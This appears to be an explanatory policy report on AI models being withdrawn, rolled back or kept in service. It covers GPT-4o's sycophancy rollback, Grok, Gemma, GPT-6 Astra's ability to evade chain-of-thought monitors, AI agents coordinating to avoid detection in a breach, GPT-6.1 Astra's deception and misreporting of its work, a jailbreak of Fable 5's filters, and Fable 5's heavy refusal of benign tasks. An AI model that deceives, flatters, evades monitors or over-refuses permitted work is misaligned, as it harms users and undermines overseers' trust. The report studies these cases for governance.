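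The reliability of a flagged report depends on who sent it as well as on the test. Suppose a test flags 90% of real reports and 5% of false ones. If 300 of 1,000 reports from vetted researchers were real, the test would flag 270 real reports and 35 false ones, so 89% of its flags would be correct. A rule could reasonably allow automatic suspension when the test flags a vetted researcher's report, and require a further check when it flags an anonymous one.

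A two-stage rule adds that further check. If a second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it confirms about 16 of the 18 real alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones. About 87% of the resulting withdrawals would be justified. If both tests tend to make the same mistakes, and the second confirms half of the false alarms, only about 40% of withdrawals would be justified.

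In cybersecurity cases, a second reviewer who sees only the same conversation as the first will probably be misled in the same way. Professional testers and criminals both write code that exploits a flaw, and Anthropic notes that they differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. The second stage should therefore use different evidence, such as the customer's identity, proof that the target's owner agreed to the test, or an attempt to get the same output from another tool.

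The first stage can also have a milder consequence. At Larkspur, a flag could immediately block the subject or freeze the accounts involved, and the second check could decide within four hours whether to suspend L4. Over the year, this would result in 67 narrow restrictions and about 19 suspensions. About four of the 20 real alarms would never lead to a suspension because one of the two tests would have cleared them. For those, Larkspur would still need a manual route, which clause D lacks.

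## When companies withdrew models on their own judgment

Companies have usually withdrawn deployed models because users posted embarrassing outputs, and rarely because a test result crossed a threshold. In the best-known voluntary cases, from Microsoft's Tay in 2016 to Google's Gemma in 2025, no published rule required the company to act. OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is the most instructive of these cases because the company later explained what its testers had noticed before the launch and why it released the update anyway.

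### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions.

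The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

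Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had expert staff try the model, and ran a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

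The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Some worried about the model's changed tone, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. The faulty version had by then been in general use for about three days. Other developers could also apply a partial fix within hours instead of waiting for a complete one.

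OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require the rollback, since it deals with severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Afterwards the company changed its release rules in several ways:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch review.
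- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These commitments are all about launches. OpenAI did not say what test result or volume of complaints would make it roll back the next bad update, or how soon. Its staff would again have to decide over a weekend whether the fault was serious enough. (OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether on February 13, 2026, as Halder (2026), in *GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 No Longer Available on ChatGPT*, reports, but that was a retirement.)

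### Grok and Gemma

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that answers anyone who tags it. On July 8, 2025, the account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and stopped the account from replying in text the same day. In an apology on July 12, the company blamed a code change from the night of July 7 that had been active for 16 hours. The change had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the posts the bot was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, which led the bot to echo extremist users.

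According to xAI, the underlying language model was not at fault. The company left the rest of the Grok service running and launched a new model, Grok 4, a day after the posts. If the diagnosis was right, the narrow remedy was correct, because replacing the model would have left the bad instructions in place. But outsiders had little evidence for the diagnosis beyond xAI's word, and the company had given a similar explanation in May, when the same account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed that incident on an unauthorised edit to the bot's instructions and promised stricter review of such edits and round-the-clock monitoring, but those measures did not prevent the July posts.

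No published rule required xAI to silence the account. The shutdown clause in its Risk Management Framework dates from the following month and concerns catastrophes. Several governments later acted against Grok, but over its sexualised images of real people.

Gemma is a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. In a letter dated October 30, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, had invented an allegation and cited links that did not support it. She told Google to shut the model down until it could control it. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio a day later, explaining that people who were not developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use it had never intended.

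Google had removed the means of access that ordinary people were most likely to use, but developers could still reach Gemma through a programming interface, and the weights were still available for download. The model could still make the same false statement there. A partial withdrawal may be reasonable for this kind of fault, since a developer who knows that small models invent facts is less likely to believe what the model says. It would not help against a jailbreak, because the people who want to exploit one would download the weights.

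### The older cases and the limits of the record

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and took it offline in under a day after users taught it to post racist abuse. A week later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and removed it again. In November 2022, Meta closed the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, after it wrote fluent falsehoods in the style of research. Meta left the model available to researchers. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people in February 2024, after it had drawn Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. Google's head of AI, Demis Hassabis, expected the feature back within weeks, but it returned after about six months.

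| Case | Fault | What the company withdrew | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Racist and abusive posts | The whole chatbot | Under a day from launch |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Convincing scientific falsehoods | The public demonstration | About three days from launch |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Historically false images | Images of people | About three weeks from launch, but only days after the complaints spread |
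| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and harmful agreement | The latest update | Four days from the start of the release, plus a day to finish |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Text replies on X | 16 hours from the code change |
| Gemma, October 2025 | Invented criminal allegation | Access through AI Studio | A day from the senator's letter |

These cases show that a company can withdraw a hosted model, or part of one, within hours or days. The companies also gave up fairly little. Tay and Galactica were experiments, Gemini and Grok each lost one function, and ChatGPT's users got back the version they had been using the week before. None of the companies withdrew its main product from paying customers without a replacement, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a company would do that voluntarily.

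Six cases in about ten years are too few to support a rate or a trend, and they are the ones that drew publicity. Someone who gets a racist joke from a chatbot may well post it online, while someone who gets working instructions for a nerve agent has good reason to keep quiet. The list would therefore be full of withdrawals over offensive and false outputs even if companies were just as quick to withdraw models for dangerous abilities.

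Quiet rollbacks are missing as well. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, each combining many smaller adjustments. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A company that updates a model without telling anyone can also reverse the update without telling anyone, and most users would have no way to find out. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's first statement short on detail and thought it more notable that the company had published one at all. Several journalists were already looking into the story when the statement came out. If the fault had been less amusing, the public might not know about the rollback, the testers' doubts or the changes to the release rules.

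### A known fault and a model that stayed up

Cases in which a company kept a faulty model in use are even harder to count, because the company has nothing to announce. One early example became public only because journalists had access to the product. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, threatened some testers and declared its love for a *New York Times* columnist. Microsoft had found that long conversations could confuse the model, so it kept the chatbot running and limited each conversation to five exchanges. The limit worked reasonably well and inconvenienced users little. If Microsoft had been required to withdraw the chatbot for "severe misbehaviour", it would have had to give up a remedy that was probably good enough.

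GPT-6 Astra is a more serious example, and its weakness is public because OpenAI disclosed it. In August 2026 the company paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model over its hacking ability. In testing, Astra built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a certain file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control. OpenAI concluded that the model met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It required safeguards against both human misuse and unauthorised action by the model, and it released Astra on September 3.

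The remaining weakness concerned monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other software to check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. The company also found that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. Six days after the release, it added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the lack of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in every setting.

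The timing was bad for OpenAI, which had admitted in July that its AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an oversight letter, Rep. Casar's office named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two models involved and noted that OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test. The breach is therefore better evidence of how well OpenAI controlled its own testing than of how the version of Sol that customers used would behave. But it made monitoring an urgent concern, because the agents had coordinated to avoid detection.

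In a letter on September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why, so soon after the breach, OpenAI had deployed a model that it knew to be harder to monitor, and whether technical changes in Astra would make later investigations harder (Blumenthal, 2026). He did not ask for a withdrawal.

Senator Chris Van Hollen went further the next day. According to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, a Chinese news item, he asked OpenAI to explain the risk standard under which it had approved the release, and to stop offering the models immediately if it could not show that they could be monitored safely enough. He wanted an answer by September 17. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), pointed to the company's published investigation of the Hugging Face breach and its work on security. On September 29 Van Hollen was still waiting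 for answers to "key questions", according to a post reproduced in lamplighter's *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), a thread on the Drudge Retort forum.

Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio a day after a letter from Senator Blackburn, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra in service after one from Senator Van Hollen. Neither senator had the power to order a withdrawal. Google gave up only a minor way to access a free model, while OpenAI would have had to withdraw its newest flagship. The evidence in the letters also differed, since Blackburn could quote a false statement while Van Hollen pointed to a weakness that might never hurt anyone and would be hard to notice if it did.

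### OpenAI cancels the next model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers.

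Before the GPT-4o episode, faults like these would probably not have stopped a launch, because OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. In 2025, it committed to treating deception as a reason to block a launch. The company has not said that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of that commitment, but the commitment calls for that decision.

Academics in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also said that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause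 harm.

IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the cancellation applied only to the October update and did not affect GPT-6 Astra. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Senator Van Hollen connected the two models by mentioning his earlier request that OpenAI reevaluate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

A single standard could explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but kept GPT-6 Astra in use. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive, so the older model may have passed the test that the newer one failed. To show that OpenAI was more lenient with a model that was already earning money, someone would have to show that it found the same fault in a deployed model and left that model in use.

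OpenAI's written commitments are better evidence of a gap between the rules for launching a model and those for rolling one back. Since May 2025, a tester's unease has been enough in principle to block a launch, but no stated threshold obliges the company to roll back a model on the same grounds. OpenAI widened the gap by tightening the rule for launches while leaving rollbacks to judgment.

### Whether the bar for withdrawal should be higher

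Part of the gap is justified, because withdrawing a model disrupts customers more than cancelling one. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers kept using the models they already had. If it had withdrawn GPT-6 Astra, they would have had to test an older model, rewrite their instructions and perhaps halt work that the older model could not do.

In the earlier example, withdrawing a model caused a loss of 20, and leaving a dangerous model in use caused a harm of 1,000. Suppose 5 of the 20 is the loss of the better model, which customers also suffer if the company never releases it, and the other 15 is disruption. Someone who counted everybody's losses would hold the model back if the chance of danger exceeded 0.5%, but would withdraw it only above 2%. At 1%, that person could consistently refuse to launch the model but leave it in use if it had already been launched.

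A company that bears a tenth of the harm would set both bars ten times higher, at 5% for launching and 20% for withdrawal. It would then decline to launch a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous if it learned of the risk before the launch, but keep the model in use if it learned afterwards. The public would want the model out of use in either case. The company also has a reason to put off the difficult tests until after the launch, when a bad result is less likely to stop it from offering the model. A stricter bar for launching strengthens that incentive unless the bar for withdrawal becomes stricter too.

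Experience with a deployed model can also justify leaving it up. Suppose tests suggest a 10% chance of a serious fault, and such a fault would come to light within a month of public use 80% of the time. After a month without trouble, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the fault is hard to notice and would come to light just 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. GPT-6 Astra's weakness is hard to notice, because a model that can evade its monitors may misbehave without leaving evidence. OpenAI could therefore take little reassurance from a September without visible trouble.

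Whether a withdrawal makes people safer also depends on the model that replaces the withdrawn one. If OpenAI had returned its customers to GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have been using a model that the company's own tests found more likely to break safety restrictions. Withdrawing Astra might have removed its particular weakness but left people less safe overall. However, only OpenAI had the full results, and it had an interest in this conclusion. An outside evaluator could have checked it by running the same tests on both models.

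Car recall law handles the problem by applying one definition of a defect and varying the remedy. In the United States, a dealer may not hand over a new car under recall until it is repaired, but existing owners can usually keep driving theirs in the meantime. By analogy, a fault that blocks an AI model's launch would oblige the developer to address the fault in any deployed model that shares it, though not always by withdrawing the model.

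Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, so a separate standard for withdrawal cannot apply to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this irreversibility as his reason for delaying the company's open-weight model in 2025, Samaa TV reported.

For hosted models, much of the disruption depends on how long customers have had the model. ChatGPT's users had had the faulty GPT-4o update for less than a week, and reverting it caused them almost no disruption. GPT-6 Astra had been out for seven days when Van Hollen wrote. Withdrawing a model after a year could break thousands of products. The case for requiring stronger grounds for withdrawal is therefore weakest just after a launch, which is also when a developer knows least about how the model behaves in public.

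A drafter could use this by giving each new model a probation period. Larkspur's policy could require the company to keep L3 running for 30 days after it launches L4. Any finding in those 30 days that would have blocked the launch would require a rollback, unless L3 has the same fault or a worse one. After that, Larkspur could apply a higher bar for rollback, set in advance and in writing. Larkspur would then gain little by postponing a test until the week after launch, but it could still postpone one until the second month. To prevent that, the policy would have to list the tests and require Larkspur to finish them before the probation ends.

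## When governments ordered a model off the market

Governments have forced AI services offline only a few times, and in the best-known cases the law allowed officials to act but did not clearly require them to. The largest case began on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off all customers worldwide. Italy had earlier acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek under privacy law, and in January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok over sexualised images.

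### Three days on sale

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

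That week, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to him the same day, Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

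Events on Friday moved quickly (all times are Eastern):

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, according to one of them.
- At 1 p.m., a source at Anthropic says, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe.
- At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
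- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. The government had not yet backed its demand with a legal order. It did so in the letter, which also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

### What the letter required

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a "foreign person" anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could apply through a government website, and the requirement would last until another letter changed or cancelled it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The letter did not order a shutdown, and US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models.

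Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A hastily built check would have been risky. If 100 million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5 and it had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have given 100,000 people access without a licence, despite a letter threatening prosecution.

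The order may also have required much less than Anthropic assumed. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot or programming interface (Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*). On his reading, Anthropic would mainly have had to keep the weights in the country and away from its foreign staff. The company was unlikely to risk criminal penalties to test that reading. Although the order covered only foreigners, it therefore led to the worldwide shutdown that officials had failed to get by telephone.

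US allies lost access too. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was partway through evaluating both models. President Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the government's side that weekend. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Another senior official blamed the company's "recklessness"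 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the episode a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, every leading developer would have to stop releasing models.

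The government and Anthropic agree that the government asked for a withdrawal before it ordered one, and that Anthropic did not comply. They disagree about whether the company had enough information to take the request seriously. Amazon had already sent Anthropic its findings, so the company had some information, but engineers can fix little in 90 minutes when a demand doesn't specify the threat. Anthropic could perhaps have offered to block the whole category of prompts temporarily while it worked on a better filter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

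Anthropic has published better evidence than the government on the technical question. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it tested eight models on the single exploit. All eight could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Such a finding would score low for capability gain on the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed.

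These tests covered only the vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported. A technique that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that no weaker model could, and repeating the easy cases cannot rule that out. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution, and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and she thought the government's reaction was "way out of line" with what they had found. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that officials responded by calling her a "radical Democrat". That label has no bearing on whether her review was right. Nearly 150 security leaders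 signed an open letter against the order. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they argued that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Many of the signatories defend against hackers and had an interest in getting the tools back, but a model that helped attackers would also harm them.

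The government has not published its own evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body (S&P Global (2026)). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had before and after the suspension and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought the safeguards were strong, even though weak safeguards were supposedly the reason for the order.

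### Was the jailbreak the real trigger?

Amazon's report concerned the filters on Fable 5, but the letter also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Other worries may explain why Mythos 5 was included. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic says that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

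Politics is another possible explanation. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. That shows hostility within the administration, but it doesn't prove that hostility caused the order. Officials who disliked Anthropic could also have been right about its model.

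An administration official gave a simpler reason for singling out Anthropic, telling Axios that other companies' models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests the government could have been applying. It could have been restricting models based on the risk they add, or restricting any model with a sensitive ability, whether or not similar models are available.

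Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses the first test but is irrelevant to the second. Hoefer acknowledges the case for the second test, because nobody can call back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that a model adds something new may take too long. The second test is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but it would cover nearly every leading model. The official mixes the two tests by comparing Mythos with other models without saying what the jailbreak added.

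The letter refers to an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use but doesn't mention hacking or jailbreaks, so it does not settle the matter. Anthropic could not have worked out from that wording what it had to fix.

### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately and without public consultation. It has often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that using a letter was not new, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

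The hardest step in the government's case is showing that using a hosted model counts as an export. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as sending it to that person's home country. A Chinese engineer at Anthropic who can open the model's weights file probably receives the technology under this rule, but a foreign student who types a question and reads the answer sees no weights, design or source code.

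Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to call that exchange a release. The export bureau has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule already excludes something similar, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

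*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers Commerce another argument. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing controlled items, and some attack software is controlled. An answer that helped a foreigner build such software might therefore itself be an export. This would support a ban on those particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which is in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

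The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter also barred Canadians and Britons. Another rule exempts software that its maker has distributed widely, and Anthropic could plausibly rely on that exemption, according to the Harvard essay.

Opinions on the case varied widely. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Phillips-Robins wrote that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". The export lawyer Loveless found the government's case persuasive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have long covered software and other intangible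 technology, and that if a jailbreak might give foreigners hacking abilities, it is prudent to stop the transfer first and argue about the details later.

Loveless makes a good argument for having such a power, but does not explain why an answer shown on a screen counts as an export. The sceptics have the stronger argument on that question. The government's position on the weights is much stronger, but controlling the weights alone would not have taken the models away from customers. It would have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the safeguards.

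No court had settled these points when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on June 23 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic did not join the suit. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Did Commerce have to act?

Commerce chose to act, since the regulation behind the letter provides only that the bureau "may" inform a company that it needs a licence. The letter also cited the Act's section on emerging technologies, under which the Secretary of Commerce "shall" establish appropriate controls. But that duty covers only technology that several departments have together identified as essential to national security, through a process that includes public notice and comment.

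Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later testified that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. If nobody had identified Fable 5 through that process, the duty never arose, and the department could not easily cite the section as a source of power either. A similar gap decided the antibiotics case, where the agency's duty depended on a finding it had not formally made.

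The House members also asked what standard the department had applied, whether other models met it, who could restore access and on what criteria. In an ordinary product recall, someone affected could look up most of this in the statute without having to ask.

### The terms of the return

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but later resumed, and on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable 5 stayed under the controls, as *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports, and Lutnick kept the right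 to change the list at any time.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This was reasonable, because the government could name every organisation that would have it. This sequence also suggests that Commerce could have issued a narrower order on June 12, exempting the existing Mythos customers it trusted, much as Larkspur's clause C exempts the hospital.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day on its own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments by Anthropic in the letter: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and to report malicious activity. The precise terms are not public.

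Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. A medical device maker would have had a hearing within 10 days of a stop order, in this case by June 22, and a food company within two days. Anthropic instead met with the officials who had issued the order and could decide for themselves when to lift it.

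Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, share news of significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government tests, and monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. No law required any of this, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary testing scheme in the president's June executive order.

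### What the fix cost users

Users noticed one condition, Anthropic's new filter. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company has not given a figure for the increase.

Fable 5 had been strict even before the suspension. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent testers:

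- On a broad set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to answer about 8% of the tasks.
- On a test of long computer tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35%.
- Vals AI, another tester, found that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.
- On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut its score from 93% to 56%.

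These percentages come from difficult, science-heavy tests, so an ordinary user would have seen fewer refusals. The complaints grew after July 1. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that users found basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted than before. Anthropic said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

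The security benefit is less clear. When the new filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. For the flaws in Amazon's report, the filter may mostly have changed which model supplies the answer. It would do more good if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that only Mythos-class models have, as the government seems to have feared. In either case, the filter makes things worse for programmers.

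### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to force a major chatbot offline. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.

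The order concerned data and did not require OpenAI to close ChatGPT. But a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy. Like Anthropic, it withdrew the service because it had no practical way to comply while keeping it running. However, OpenAI could limit its block to Italy, because a website can estimate a visitor's country from their internet address, though it cannot determine their nationality from their connection.

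The evidence was easier to assess than in the Fable case. Anyone could read OpenAI's privacy notice or open an account without proving their age, and OpenAI had acknowledged the bug. The Garante acted before answering the harder legal question of whether a company may train a model on personal data from the web. It gave OpenAI no real warning, but gave the company 20 days to explain how it would respond.

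On April 11 the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do for the order to be lifted. By April 30 the company had to publish a clearer notice, change the legal basis it claimed for training, let people object to the use of their data or have errors dealt with, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a fuller system of age checks. ChatGPT returned on April 28. OpenAI had received a list of conditions in less than two weeks and could use it to tell when it had done enough, an advantage Anthropic never had.

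The Garante's action against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went less smoothly. On January 28, 2025, it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They had 20 days to answer but replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this reply wholly unsatisfactory and on January 30 ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again with immediate effect.

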